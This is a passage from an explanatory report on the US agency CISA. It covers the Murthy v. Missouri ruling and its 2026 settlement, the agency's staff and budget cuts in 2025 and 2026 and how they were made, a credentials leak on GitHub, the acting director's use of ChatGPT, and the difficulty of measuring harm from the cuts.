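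The criticism is fair, because the judges had the same evidence both times and hardly explained why they read it differently the second time. Their point about fact-checking still deserves an answer, because a platform that asks the government whether a post is true gives up some of its independence. But the election office is the best source on a question such as whether a polling place has closed, and a newspaper would ask it too.

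The Supreme Court suspended the injunction that October and threw it out on 26 June 2024. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, it held by six votes to three that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion decided only that question, so the Court did not rule on the merits of the plaintiffs' claims.

To get an order against future censorship, the plaintiffs needed to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something a defendant did. The justices looked for evidence of that risk in past restrictions, asking whether a particular agency had pressed a particular platform about a topic before the platform restricted a plaintiff's posts on it. They faulted the Fifth Circuit for grouping all the agencies together and all the platforms together.

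Hoft was the plaintiff with the clearest connection to CISA's election work. The Partnership had listed his website among the main sources of false election stories. But he gave no evidence that the restrictions on him were likely traceable to CISA. In the example he relied on, Twitter had applied its own rule against posting intimate images without consent. Hines had a stronger claim, but it concerned Facebook, Covid, the White House and the health agencies. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent concentrated on her and on White House pressure.

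### What the Supreme Court left undecided

The ruling did not establish that CISA had acted lawfully. Because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the justices never decided whether any official had crossed the line into coercion. They also didn't say whether "significant encouragement" without a threat is enough, or how much official fact-checking a platform can accept before its decisions stop being its own. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote in *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* that a later case might force the Court to give more guidance on that boundary. ("Jawboning" means using informal pressure to get a private company to do something.)

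A few weeks earlier, in NRA v. Vullo, the Court had unanimously held that officials may not use threats against companies to punish or suppress someone else's speech. The case concerned a claim that New York's chief financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. CISA never had the direct power over Facebook or Twitter that the regulator had over the insurers.

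The standing rule also makes secret government requests hard to challenge, though the Court had good reason not to assume that officials caused every removal. A user whose post disappears normally gets at most a notice from the platform and can't see whether a government official complained. The emails that could prove it may come out only after a lawsuit begins. FIRE, a free-speech group, said it was concerned about what the decision would mean for future plaintiffs.

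### The 2026 settlement

The case went back to Judge Doughty. By the time the two sides settled, Trump was president again and his administration agreed with much of what the plaintiffs had alleged. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the doctors who had sued, had left the case to run the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants.

Doughty approved the settlement on 25 March 2026. For ten years, CISA, the surgeon general and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may not threaten to punish social media companies to make them suppress protected speech, or take over their decisions about what to remove. The limits are narrow:

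- They cover only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.
- They protect only posts by the plaintiffs, including the two state governments when they speak officially.
- They leave the agencies free to give companies information and to say that a post is wrong, provided they don't attach a threat.
- If an agency breaks the agreement, the court can order it to retract its statement but cannot fine it.

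Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that the Brownstone Institute, which has been sympathetic to the plaintiffs, called the government's concessions "decorative". Both sides agreed that nobody should treat the settlement as an admission or as evidence that the allegations were true. Eric Schmitt, who had filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general and was by then a senator, wrongly announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech.

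In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (2026), Renée DiResta argued that the government "wanted to lose". She helped lead the Partnership's Stanford team, so she has a stake in the argument, but the text of the settlement supports her main point. It permits most of what CISA did. The agency could resume forwarding election officials' reports without breaking the agreement, as long as it threatened nobody.

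Politics is the bigger obstacle. At a July 2025 hearing, Sean Plankey, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, said it was not the agency's job to "determine the truths" on social media, according to *Hawley Secures Pledge from Trump Nominee* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office.

### Can an agency without power still apply pressure?

Officials can pressure companies into suppressing speech even when they have no power to regulate them, as the Rhode Island book commission did. Another example is Backpage v. Dart, a 2015 case that Techdirt discusses. An Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for a website that ran sex advertisements. He had no authority to regulate either company, but he hinted at legal trouble, and both cut off the site within days. A federal appeals court ordered him to stop. Intermediaries give way easily because they have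 little to gain from defending someone else's speech, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users loses almost nothing by deleting one post.

CISA's position had some of these features. It belonged to the same department as immigration and border enforcement, and it joined the FBI in regular meetings with the platforms. In its disclaimer, CISA told companies they were free to ignore the reports, but it also mentioned law enforcement. There was an innocent reason for this, since some reports involved possible crimes, but a nervous company lawyer could still have read it as a threat.

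There is little evidence that companies felt threatened by CISA. The disclaimer was polite and said the agency would not retaliate, and nobody has shown that a platform removed a post because it feared retaliation. Some of the political pressure in 2020 was also against removing posts. That May, Trump signed an executive order aimed at weakening platforms' legal protections because he thought they were suppressing conservatives. A company worried about angering the government that autumn therefore had reason to leave his supporters' posts up.

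The record therefore supports a narrower charge than censorship. Out of public view, CISA helped officials ask private companies to act against Americans' lawful speech, knowing that the companies might remove it. CISA had influence because the platforms trusted it, and it relies on the same kind of trust to persuade a utility to fix a faulty pump controller. But the utility can weigh that advice and reject it, while a person whose post CISA reported had no chance to reply and usually never learned that the government was involved.

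CISA could have reduced this problem without giving up much by limiting its reports to false voting instructions, fake official accounts and threats, and by publishing each report after the election with the platform's decision. Instead, many Americans first learned about switchboarding from a lawsuit and a congressional investigation, both led by people who already believed it was censorship.

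## What was cut in 2025 and 2026, and how?

CISA lost about a third of its employees between early 2025 and March 2026, and Congress cut its annual budget by about 9 percent. The staff losses came first, with about 1,000 employees gone by June 2025, before any congressional committee had voted on President Trump's plan to shrink the agency. Congress sets CISA's budget, but the administration controls its staffing and found several ways to reduce it without a new law.

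### Dismissals and buyouts

In mid-February 2025 DHS dismissed about 130 CISA employees who were still on probation, a trial period that usually covers the first year or two in a federal job. The administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government, who were the easiest to remove because they have few rights of appeal. CISA lost specialists it had just recruited.

A group of states sued, and on 13 March James Bredar, a federal judge in Maryland, found that the dismissals were probably an unlawful mass layoff because the states had not received the required advance notice. He ordered DHS and other departments to reinstate the employees temporarily. CISA took its people back but put them on paid leave. On 9 April an appeals court suspended the order, allowing the departments to dismiss the employees again, and most of CISA's probationary staff seem to have gained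 only a few more weeks' pay.

Buyouts removed far more people. In late January 2025, the administration offered most federal employees a "deferred resignation", letting them stop working but stay on the payroll until the end of September. DHS made a second round of offers in April under its Workforce Transition Program and gave employees a week to decide. A memo of 7 April added early retirement and, for some jobs, a lump sum of up to $25,000, according to Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*.

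Employees who were offered money to leave had little reason to feel secure if they stayed. In the same week, news organizations reported that CISA was planning to remove about 1,300 people, including contractors, and Trump ordered the review of the agency's conduct that accompanied his memorandum against Christopher Krebs. Officials had not yet decided who would lose their jobs. An employee who turned down the money might be laid off later on worse terms, so these departures were only formally voluntary.

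*CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reports that more than 600 people left in the second round, or closer to 700 by some accounts. On the eve of the first congressional vote, an unnamed employee told Geller that the agency had lost about 1,000 people and was "down to around 2,200", an estimate that later official figures support. Those who left included many senior and mid-level career officials. Because employees decided for themselves whether to take a buyout, CISA could not limit the losses to the work it valued least.

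### Reassignments and layoffs

In October 2025 DHS ordered some of CISA's remaining staff to take jobs elsewhere in the department, mainly at agencies that arrest and deport immigrants, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Some would have to move to another part of the country, and those who refused risked dismissal. Forced transfers reduce CISA's staff but not the total federal workforce, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs. DHS does not seem to have published how many people it moved.

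Formal layoffs came last. On 10 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the administration told a court that DHS had begun laying off 176 people. CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division was a main target. Federal layoffs normally require 60 days' notice and follow rules that favor employees with longer service, so they are slower and easier to stop than buyouts. The law that reopened the government in November required agencies to reverse layoffs they had begun during the shutdown and barred new ones until the end of January 2026. Layoffs therefore probably account for only a small part of CISA's staff losses.

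### Cancelled contracts

These figures exclude contractors, who did much of CISA's technical work. Geller reported that many left after the agency abruptly cancelled their contracts. The plan that leaked in April called for cutting the number of contractors by 40 percent, but there is no reliable public count of how many left.

One of the contracts that ended in early 2025 supplied testers for a "red team", a group that checks an organization's defenses by trying to break in. A member of the team said more than 100 people had lost their work. CISA replied that its red teams were still operating and that it was ending contracts to save money and avoid duplication.

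Its later budget documents don't fit that explanation well. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting $19.3 million from the program that tests the defenses of critical infrastructure. It expected this to reduce the work by about 60 percent, or "potentially 240 fewer" penetration tests, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. That would save about $80,000 per test. The cut may be reasonable, but if the tests had merely duplicated each other, CISA could have cut the money and kept most of the service.

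### The end of MS-ISAC funding

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) helped state and local governments defend their networks. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit in New York State, ran it with federal money for about two decades. Membership was free, and more than 18,000 public bodies had joined, including states, counties, school districts and public hospitals.

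In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year, which ended its funding for the election center, the EI-ISAC, and for some of the MS-ISAC's services. The nonprofit paid for those MS-ISAC services itself for six months. CISA let its agreement with the nonprofit expire on 30 September, and the MS-ISAC then began charging for membership. DHS also barred states from using that year's federal cybersecurity grants to pay the fees.

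None of this needed a vote in Congress. CISA had paid for the center through a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant with an end date, and no law required the agency to sign another one.

### What Congress did with the budget

On 30 May 2025, the administration published its detailed budget for fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. It asked Congress to cut CISA's funding by $495 million and reduce its funded posts from 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network. The Stakeholder Engagement Division would go from 200 posts to 53, and the division that analyzes risks across sectors from 179 to 58. The Cybersecurity Division would lose a smaller share, going from 1,267 posts to 1,063, and most of the posts it would lose were already vacant or held by people taking part in the departure program.

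Members of both parties worried about losing important skills. MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee voted eight to four on 9 June to approve a much smaller cut of $134 million. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Mark Amodei, still accused CISA of having "strayed from the authority given to it by the Congress".

The rest of Congress took almost 11 months to finish work on DHS's funding. On 14 February 2026 the department's temporary funding ran out during a dispute over immigration enforcement, and it partly shut down for the second time in five months. In a shutdown, staff whose work involves protecting life or property must keep working, and others stay at home. During the October shutdown, DHS's plan kept only about a third of CISA's employees at work. In early April the administration began paying more of the department's staff from a $10 billion border security fund that Congress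 had created the year before, as the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) describes.

Congress ended the shutdown on 30 April by funding most of the department, but not ICE or the Border Patrol. Seven months into fiscal 2026, it gave CISA $2.605 billion for the year. That was $268 million less than in 2025 but $227 million more than the administration had wanted, so Congress accepted slightly more than half of the proposed cut.

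The administration had released its fiscal 2027 budget request on 3 April, before it knew what Congress would provide for 2026. Under the request, CISA would have 2,865 posts. Because it repeated many of the previous year's proposals, adding the two requests' cuts together would count many of the same savings twice.

### The figures and why they differ

The table sets out the main figures. Most come from the Congressional Research Service, which used DHS's budget documents and federal personnel records.

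| What the figure counts | Date or fiscal year | Figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded posts | 2025 | 3,732 | |
| Funded posts, request | 2026 | 2,649 | 1,083 fewer than 2025 |
| Funded posts, request | 2027 | 2,865 | 867 fewer than 2025 |
| Employees on the payroll | September 2024 | 3,395 | |
| Employees, one insider's estimate | June 2025 | about 2,200 | about 1,000 fewer |
| Employees on the payroll | September 2025 | 3,178 | 217 fewer than a year before |
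| Employees on the payroll | March 2026 | 2,285 | 1,110 fewer than September 2024 |
| Budget, enacted | 2025 | $2.873 billion | |
| Budget, request | 2026 | $2.378 billion | $495 million less than 2025 |
| Budget, House subcommittee | 2026 | about $2.7 billion | $134 million less than 2025 |
| Budget, enacted | 2026 | $2.605 billion | $268 million less than 2025 |
| Budget, request | 2027 | $2.487 billion | $386 million less than 2025; $118 million less than 2026 |
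| Budget, House bill | 2027 | $2.4 billion | $250 million less than 2026, by Democrats' count |

A funded post is a job that CISA has money to fill, whether or not anyone holds it. In September 2024 the agency had several hundred more funded posts than employees, so the administration's request to cut 1,083 posts, leaving 2,649, would have meant losing about 750 people. By March 2026 CISA had lost 1,110 people. That left it more than 350 people below the size the administration had requested, even though Congress had provided more money than the administration asked for.

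CISA had about 2,200 employees in June 2025 by one count and 3,178 in September by another, with no reported hiring surge in between. The most likely explanation is that the September count still included people who had accepted deferred resignation and stopped working in the spring but stayed on the payroll until 30 September. The official count fell by almost 900 over the next six months. The government also changed its system for reporting personnel data in 2025, which may have introduced some inconsistencies.

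The proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding by $386 million from the 2025 level, but by only $118 million from the 2026 budget that Congress passed four weeks later. The $118 million figure understates the cut to CISA's existing work, because the request included $44 million for research, mostly on defenses against weapons of mass destruction, that the administration wanted to move to CISA from another office.

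CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found two more figures for the cut in the administration's own documents, $707 million in one and $361 million in another, and suggested that they used different baselines. The smaller figure probably covers only CISA's operations account, which pays for salaries and running costs. That account held about $2.38 billion in 2025 and would have received about $2.02 billion under the request, a difference of roughly $360 million. The $707 million figure is harder to explain, because no two annual totals in the table are that far apart. DHS did not immediately clarify it.

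The confusion continued at a Senate hearing in November 2026, where Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, spoke of a $385 million cut to CISA's budget as if it had already happened, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). That figure is close to the reduction proposed for 2027, but Congress had actually cut $268 million.

Congress does not appear to have passed a full-year spending bill for 2027. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reported that House Republicans drafted a bill with $2.4 billion for CISA. This is slightly less than the administration requested, though the Republicans also planned to use $100 million left from earlier years for the agency's main work. Under a temporary spending law, an agency normally keeps spending at about the previous year's rate, which for CISA would be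 roughly $2.6 billion.

### The administration's reasons

In its budget summaries for 2026 and 2027, the administration said it was returning CISA to its "core mission" and "eliminating weaponization and waste". It defined the core mission as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure. It used "weaponization" mainly to mean the agency's work on elections and false information.

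That work was far too small to explain the cuts, although Noem, then the secretary, publicly attributed the planned reductions to it. The whole election program accounted for only 14 of the 1,083 posts and about $40 million of the $495 million that the 2026 request proposed to cut. CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations in 2023, according to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. By the time the 2027 summary was published, the agency had already ended some of the programs the administration promised to eliminate.

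The claim about the core mission is partly true. The 2027 request would add $66 million for a program that monitors federal networks. It would also strengthen the team that supports the eight critical infrastructure sectors CISA is responsible for, and pay for 50 junior coordinators to assist its state representatives. But it would remove 71 of CISA's regional field advisers and cut 75 percent of the funding for CyberSentry, which watches for intruders on the networks of participating infrastructure companies. CISA called CyberSentry "a key capability" and said better technology would make it cheaper to run. Overall, the administration protected the federal part of its own definition of the core mission better than the part about private operators.

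Duplication is a more serious argument, because several federal and state bodies offer similar help. CISA said it cut the MS-ISAC's funding to remove redundancies, and the two organizations' services did overlap somewhat. Both warned of new threats and offered counties free scans for known flaws in their systems.

The center also provided services that CISA did not offer to most local governments. It placed sensors on members' networks to detect suspicious traffic, and it blocked their computers from connecting to known malicious websites. A county under attack could also call the MS-ISAC's staff at any hour. CISA has comparable tools for federal agencies, but it mainly offers counties external scans, which can find vulnerabilities but not an intruder already inside the network.

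Some states bought statewide access to the MS-ISAC once it began to charge. This is further evidence that it offered services CISA didn't, since governments don't usually pay for what they can get free. Many other states didn't buy access, but they may have lacked the money. CISA could reasonably have stopped funding only the services it also provided, but it let the whole agreement expire, which ended its support for the others too.

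A better argument for a smaller CISA is that the agency had grown rapidly, from 2,102 employees in September 2020 to 3,395 four years later, an increase of more than 60 percent. The cuts brought it back to roughly its size in early 2021, when few people thought it was too weak to function. But Congress has given it more to do since then, including preparing to handle mandatory incident reports.

### Rehiring in 2026

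By early 2026 the agency's leaders wanted more staff. In March Nick Andersen, the acting director, announced a plan to hire about 300 people, as Greig reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). In late June Secretary Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs. He told Congress that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be".

Mullin's own figures don't support that description. He also told the House Homeland Security Committee that CISA needed 2,800 people, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). With roughly 2,200, CISA would have nearly four-fifths of the staff he said it needed.

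Mullin's promise would also reverse only part of the cuts. Adding 600 people to the 2,285 employed in March would give CISA about 2,885, almost exactly the 2,865 posts the administration had already requested for 2027. CISA would still have about 500 fewer employees than in September 2024.

On 9 September, Andersen said that CISA had selected about 250 recruits who were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). His priorities included the cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, as well as regional field workers. The administration's 2027 budget request, which was still before Congress, would cut the number of these field workers.

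CISA can dismiss or buy out an employee in days, but a replacement may wait months for a clearance. Recruits must also consider that the agency has recently driven out a third of its staff. Experienced specialists may be especially hard to recruit because they can earn more in private companies, and the 2027 request would cut $18 million from the fund that pays bonuses to such specialists.

There is little sign that the agency had grown by November. At a House hearing that month, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked Mullin how many employees had started work. Mullin could not give a number but said CISA had "not missed a mission". Walkinshaw put the total at roughly 2,200. His estimate may be out of date, since it matches the insider's from June 2025, but DHS offered no other figure.

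In August, Thompson, Walkinshaw and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to examine what CISA had lost and whether it could replace the missing skills. In September, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would make the agency assess its workforce the way the armed forces assess theirs, as Starks reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (2026).

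On 19 November, Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, promised senators a similar "gap analysis" but did not commit to a larger agency. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he said, adding that he would ask for more if his analysis showed a need (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

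## What damage have the cuts done?

The cuts have reduced what CISA can do, and the department that made them is now trying to reverse some of them. Nobody has shown that the cuts led to a successful attack, but this is weak reassurance because CISA publishes little about the work it has stopped doing, and victims rarely know whether a better-staffed agency would have warned them.

### Services before and after 2025

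CISA changed what it counted in its yearly reviews, so it is hard to tell from them whether the agency did less after losing so many people. The 2024 figures in this table come from the review that CISA published at the end of Jen Easterly's time as director. The 2025 figures come from official highlights of the next review, reproduced in HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*.

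| Service | 2024 review | 2025 highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious connections blocked on federal networks | 1.26 billion | 2.62 billion |
| Alerts, advisories and other publications | almost 1,300, from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | more than 1,600 |
| Security exercises | 200 for election offices over two years, 27 for schools, no overall total | 148 in all |
| Early warnings of ransomware | 2,131 by November | no figure |
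| Vulnerable control devices traced by subpoena | more than 1,200 | no figure |
| Incidents triaged | no figure | more than 30,000 |

Only the first row measures roughly the same thing in both years, and its figure doubled. The increase could mean better protection, more attacks, or both. Blocking is also largely automatic, so it can continue after many people have left.

The number of exercises is a better measure of the work that needs staff. Before 2025, CISA ran about 127 a year for election offices and schools alone. In 2025 it ran 148 in total, including those for companies, ports, emergency services and everyone else. This suggests a decline, though CISA would have run fewer election exercises in the year after a presidential election anyway.

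The missing figure for ransomware warnings matters most, because a timely warning can stop an attack. Greig reported that David Stern, who drove the program, has left the agency. Stern's last running total, more than 4,300 warnings, was about 900 higher than CISA's total in November 2024. Without a year-end count, it's impossible to tell whether the pace fell.

There don't seem to be comparable figures for vulnerability scans or regional visits after the cuts. The expected loss of 240 penetration tests, which implies that CISA was planning about 400 a year, comes from the administration's proposed budget for 2027. It doesn't show how many tests CISA has stopped doing.

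DHS offered states $279.9 million in cybersecurity grants for fiscal 2024 and $91.7 million for fiscal 2025. This drop had little to do with the 2025 cuts, because Congress had scheduled most of it in the 2021 infrastructure law that created the grants.

### What officials and former staff say

Almost everyone who has described the effects of the cuts has a stake in how those effects are judged. State officials lost free services, former employees saw programs they had built shrink, Democrats in Congress oppose the administration, and CISA's leaders work for it.

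In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to CISA that states and industry had reported disruption to its services. His letter, reproduced in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), doesn't name the states or companies, and he was sponsoring a bill to restore the MS-ISAC's funding at the time. He also wrote that five of CISA's ten regional directors were acting, a claim that is easier to check. CISA had been telling local governments to turn to its regional teams for help.

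Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, told the House Homeland Security Committee in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need", according to Utility Dive. He said that CISA measured its capability "by outcomes, not head count", but repeatedly declined to say how the departures had affected its work.

He also said that only about 7.5 percent of CISA's staff had left in 2025, a lower rate than in the government as a whole. An internal report that Democrats entered into the record at the same hearing listed at least 998 departures, including 65 forced reassignments, out of a workforce of about 3,400. The 7.5 percent figure can't include everyone who left, and probably excludes people who took buyouts.

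The most persuasive evidence that the cuts did harm comes from officials who had reason to play it down. At the end of March, DHS approved CISA's request to hire 329 people for "critical" positions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Secretary Mullin's claim in June that the agency was about half-staffed was exaggerated, but he would have been unlikely to make it if the cuts had done no harm.

CISA also told Congress that it had examined 301 posts left empty by the departures and found none that were "mission-critical", Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is consistent with the agency now trying to replace skills it lost, because more than 1,000 people had left and some of them probably did work it could do without.

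The clearest testimony about a lost service concerns elections. Gottumukkala told the January hearing that CISA's election security services "remain fully in place", but state officials later complained of missing exercises and break-in tests. They are in a good position to know because they would have received those services.

### The passwords on GitHub

From November 2025 to May 2026, anyone on the internet could read passwords for some of CISA's internal systems in a folder on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The folder was named "Private-CISA", and an employee of Nightwing, a CISA contractor, reportedly maintained it.

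The journalist Brian Krebs, who is not related to CISA's first director, reported the leak on 18 May. In a letter the next day, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) said the folder included keys to highly privileged accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government, along with unencrypted passwords and details of how CISA builds and tests its software. One file was named "importantAWStokens". The folder's administrator had turned off GitHub's default settings that help stop users from publishing such secrets.

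Outside researchers found the folder and alerted CISA. The GitHub account went offline soon afterwards, but the cloud keys kept working for another 48 hours, so anyone who had copied them could still have used them.

A CISA spokesperson said there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised". The agency would not say whether it had seen evidence of a breach, according to reports cited in a letter by the Office of Sen. Grassley (2026). Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked CISA whether it had replaced all the exposed credentials. The exposure was serious, but there is no public evidence that an attacker exploited it.

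The committee's Democrats suggested that a smaller workforce and the administration's "indifference to security" had created the conditions for the leak. That is plausible, since an agency with fewer staff has less time to supervise its contractors, but one careless person can leak passwords from a well-staffed agency too. CISA also had a serious security failure before the cuts. In July 2024, Grassley wrote to the agency about a cyberattack that had exposed critical information about American infrastructure. The six months before anyone noticed the folder, and the two days CISA took to disable the keys, may be better evidence of the agency's capacity than the original mistake. Only a detailed investigation could show whether staff shortages caused either delay.

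### The acting director's use of ChatGPT

In January 2026 Politico reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded CISA contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only", meaning they were sensitive but not classified. CISA said he had permission to use ChatGPT and had used it only briefly. In February Grassley wrote to the agency about the matter, which he described as an allegation. Gottumukkala lost his post later that month after a series of scandals.

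The staff cuts are hard to blame for this incident. A senior official used poor judgment with documents he was supposed to protect, and a larger staff might not have stopped him. The incident is better evidence about the quality of CISA's leadership, and probably made it harder for the agency to tell companies how to handle sensitive data.

### Why harm is hard to prove

The damage is hard to measure. When a hospital removes an intruder after a timely warning from CISA, there is no attack to count, and nobody can be sure that a hospital that lost its records would have acted on a warning it never got. Suppose CISA sent 1,000 fewer ransomware warnings in a year. In its related program for vulnerable devices, about half the owners acted after a warning. At that rate, some 500 organizations would miss a chance to protect themselves without knowing it.

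Companies also don't have to report most attacks to CISA until its CIRCIA rule takes effect. Reports will probably then rise sharply even if the number of attacks stays the same, so comparing reports from before and after the rule would make the agency's record look worse than it was.

The threats have grown too. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Representative Bennie Thompson said in September that Iran was targeting American infrastructure. In August federal agencies warned of an "active threat" from hackers using AI-written attack scripts. If successful attacks on utilities increased in 2026, some of the increase would probably have happened even if CISA had been fully staffed.

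Some alarming events don't count as damage from the cuts. In August 2025 CISA and other agencies issued a major warning about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against phone companies, but Grassley had already been asking about the campaign in November 2024, before the cuts. In November 2026 a nationwide halt to flights, a Microsoft email outage and slow banking services came within days of each other. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency had found no sign of malicious activity behind the flight halt (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

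### AI has added to the work

AI tools that find software flaws quickly have made CISA's staff shortage matter more. When someone reports a new flaw, CISA may have to coordinate with the vendor, check whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, publish advice and warn the owners of exposed equipment. In fiscal 2024, before the latest tools came out, the agency coordinated 845 cases of researchers disclosing flaws and published 427 vulnerability advisories.

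Andersen said in November that people on social media were calling the surge in newly discovered flaws a "vulnpocalypse". He did not say how much it had added to CISA's workload. If the number of flaws doubled while the staff fell by a third, each person would have three times as many to handle. Automation could reduce that burden, since defenders can use AI too, but CISA would still need people to persuade utilities to install fixes.

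CISA has also taken on new AI work. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the agency is helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. Because of this added work, restoring CISA's 2024 staffing level would not necessarily restore its 2024 capacity.

### What a fair comparison would need

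Warner's letter of June 2026 is a good start on measuring the damage. He asked how many vulnerability scans, risk assessments and incident responses CISA had provided to state and local governments in each region every year since January 2023. He also asked how many requests it had received, how many it had fulfilled and how quickly it had replied. Those figures would help show whether any fall in services came from CISA fulfilling fewer requests or from governments making fewer, although some governments may have stopped asking because they had lost trust in the agency.

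A fair comparison would also need three things that service counts can't provide:

- **Results.** CISA could check whether organizations it had warned or scanned were still fixing their flaws as quickly as before.
- **An allowance for shutdowns.** DHS was shut down for nearly four months of fiscal 2026. Before the second shutdown, CISA planned to keep only 888 of its 2,341 employees at work, according to Gottumukkala (2026), in *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*. He expected delays to assessments, training and exercises.
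- **A comparison group.** Researchers could compare counties that kept MS-ISAC membership with similar counties that lost it. They would have to allow for the fact that states that paid for membership may have been better defended already.

The request that Thompson and four other House Democrats sent to GAO on 20 August 2026 could produce some of this evidence. They wrote that "little is known" about the effects of the staff losses (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). They asked how the workforce had changed over five years, what effects CISA and its partners had identified, what data the agency used to plan staffing, and whether its hiring matched its mission.

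GAO confirmed receiving the request and said it was deciding whether to do the review. It does not appear to have announced a decision or published any findings since. A review would be useful even if GAO couldn't count the attacks that CISA failed to prevent, because auditors could examine CISA's internal records and interview the people who used to receive its help.

GAO's August 2026 report on the Federal Emergency Management Agency, another part of DHS, gives some idea of what to expect at CISA. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson* (2026), the report found that staff cuts and poor planning had jeopardized the agency's ability to carry out its core missions. This summary, from critics of the cuts, describes lost capacity, which auditors can establish much more easily than the harm that followed.

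Congress may learn more about the damage from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House committees and can subpoena the staffing and service records that CISA has not published. Thompson has said that House Democrats will investigate how the administration has used DHS (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*).

### The case that CISA is more focused

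Supporters of the cuts say CISA is now doing its main job with fewer distractions. Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, told Gottumukkala, "You're doing more with less." The agency's work on federal networks is some evidence for this. Gottumukkala said CISA issued three emergency directives in 2025 and had added 257 flaws to its catalog since Trump took office. In February 2026 it ordered agencies to deal with equipment at the edge of their networks that no longer receives security updates.

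These examples show that CISA could still identify dangerous flaws and issue orders to federal agencies, but not that it could still visit a water utility and help its only technician replace an old device. The cuts could have left federal networks about as safe as before while reducing help to everyone else. That outcome would fit the priorities in the administration's budget.

CISA has also become more stable in some respects. It has begun hiring again, and in January Gottumukkala said it planned no further reorganization. Both may have improved morale, but there is little public evidence of this. In late August it was still unclear whether CISA had hired anyone for the 329 critical positions.

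On 26 October the agency published a ten-page strategy called "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, describes it as largely a restatement of CISA's existing roles. The agency promised to start reviewing its core services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days and report on progress after a year. The review is a sensible way to decide which services to keep, but it would have been more useful before CISA lost a third of its staff.

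Some of the strategy's goals also conflict with the administration's budget. CISA says it will work with international partners and improve its exercises, but the 2027 request would eliminate its international affairs team and cut training for partners by $45 million. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the strategy mentions AI only briefly. Andersen's emphasis on resilience partly answers that criticism, because if AI tools find flaws faster than utilities can fix them, some attackers will get in, and a utility will need to keep the water running while it removes the attackers.

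### How far the evidence reaches

Strong evidence shows that CISA stopped providing some services, especially to election offices and local governments, and lost people it now says it needs. Some operators are probably getting less help or waiting longer for it, but the public figures can't show how many. There is not yet good evidence that more organizations have suffered successful attacks as a result.

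Evidence of damage from the cuts may take years to appear, if it appears at all. A utility that missed an assessment in 2025 may run without incident until an attacker finds a weakness that CISA's staff would have pointed out.

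## Would regulatory power or legal independence have protected it?

Regulatory power would probably not have protected CISA. While the agency was losing a third of its staff, the Trump administration dismissed leaders of regulators with much stronger powers and halted much of the work at one of those agencies. Firmer legal protection might have saved some of CISA's programs, but it would have kept few of the people who took buyouts.

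### The protections CISA lacks

Congress has several ways to limit a president's control over an agency. It can let the president dismiss the agency's head only "for cause", such as neglect of duty, or give the head a fixed term. It can also give the agency its own source of money, place it outside any cabinet department, and write its programs into permanent law. CISA has few of these protections. Its director has no fixed term and reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the president can dismiss the director at will, and the agency relies on Congress for money every year.

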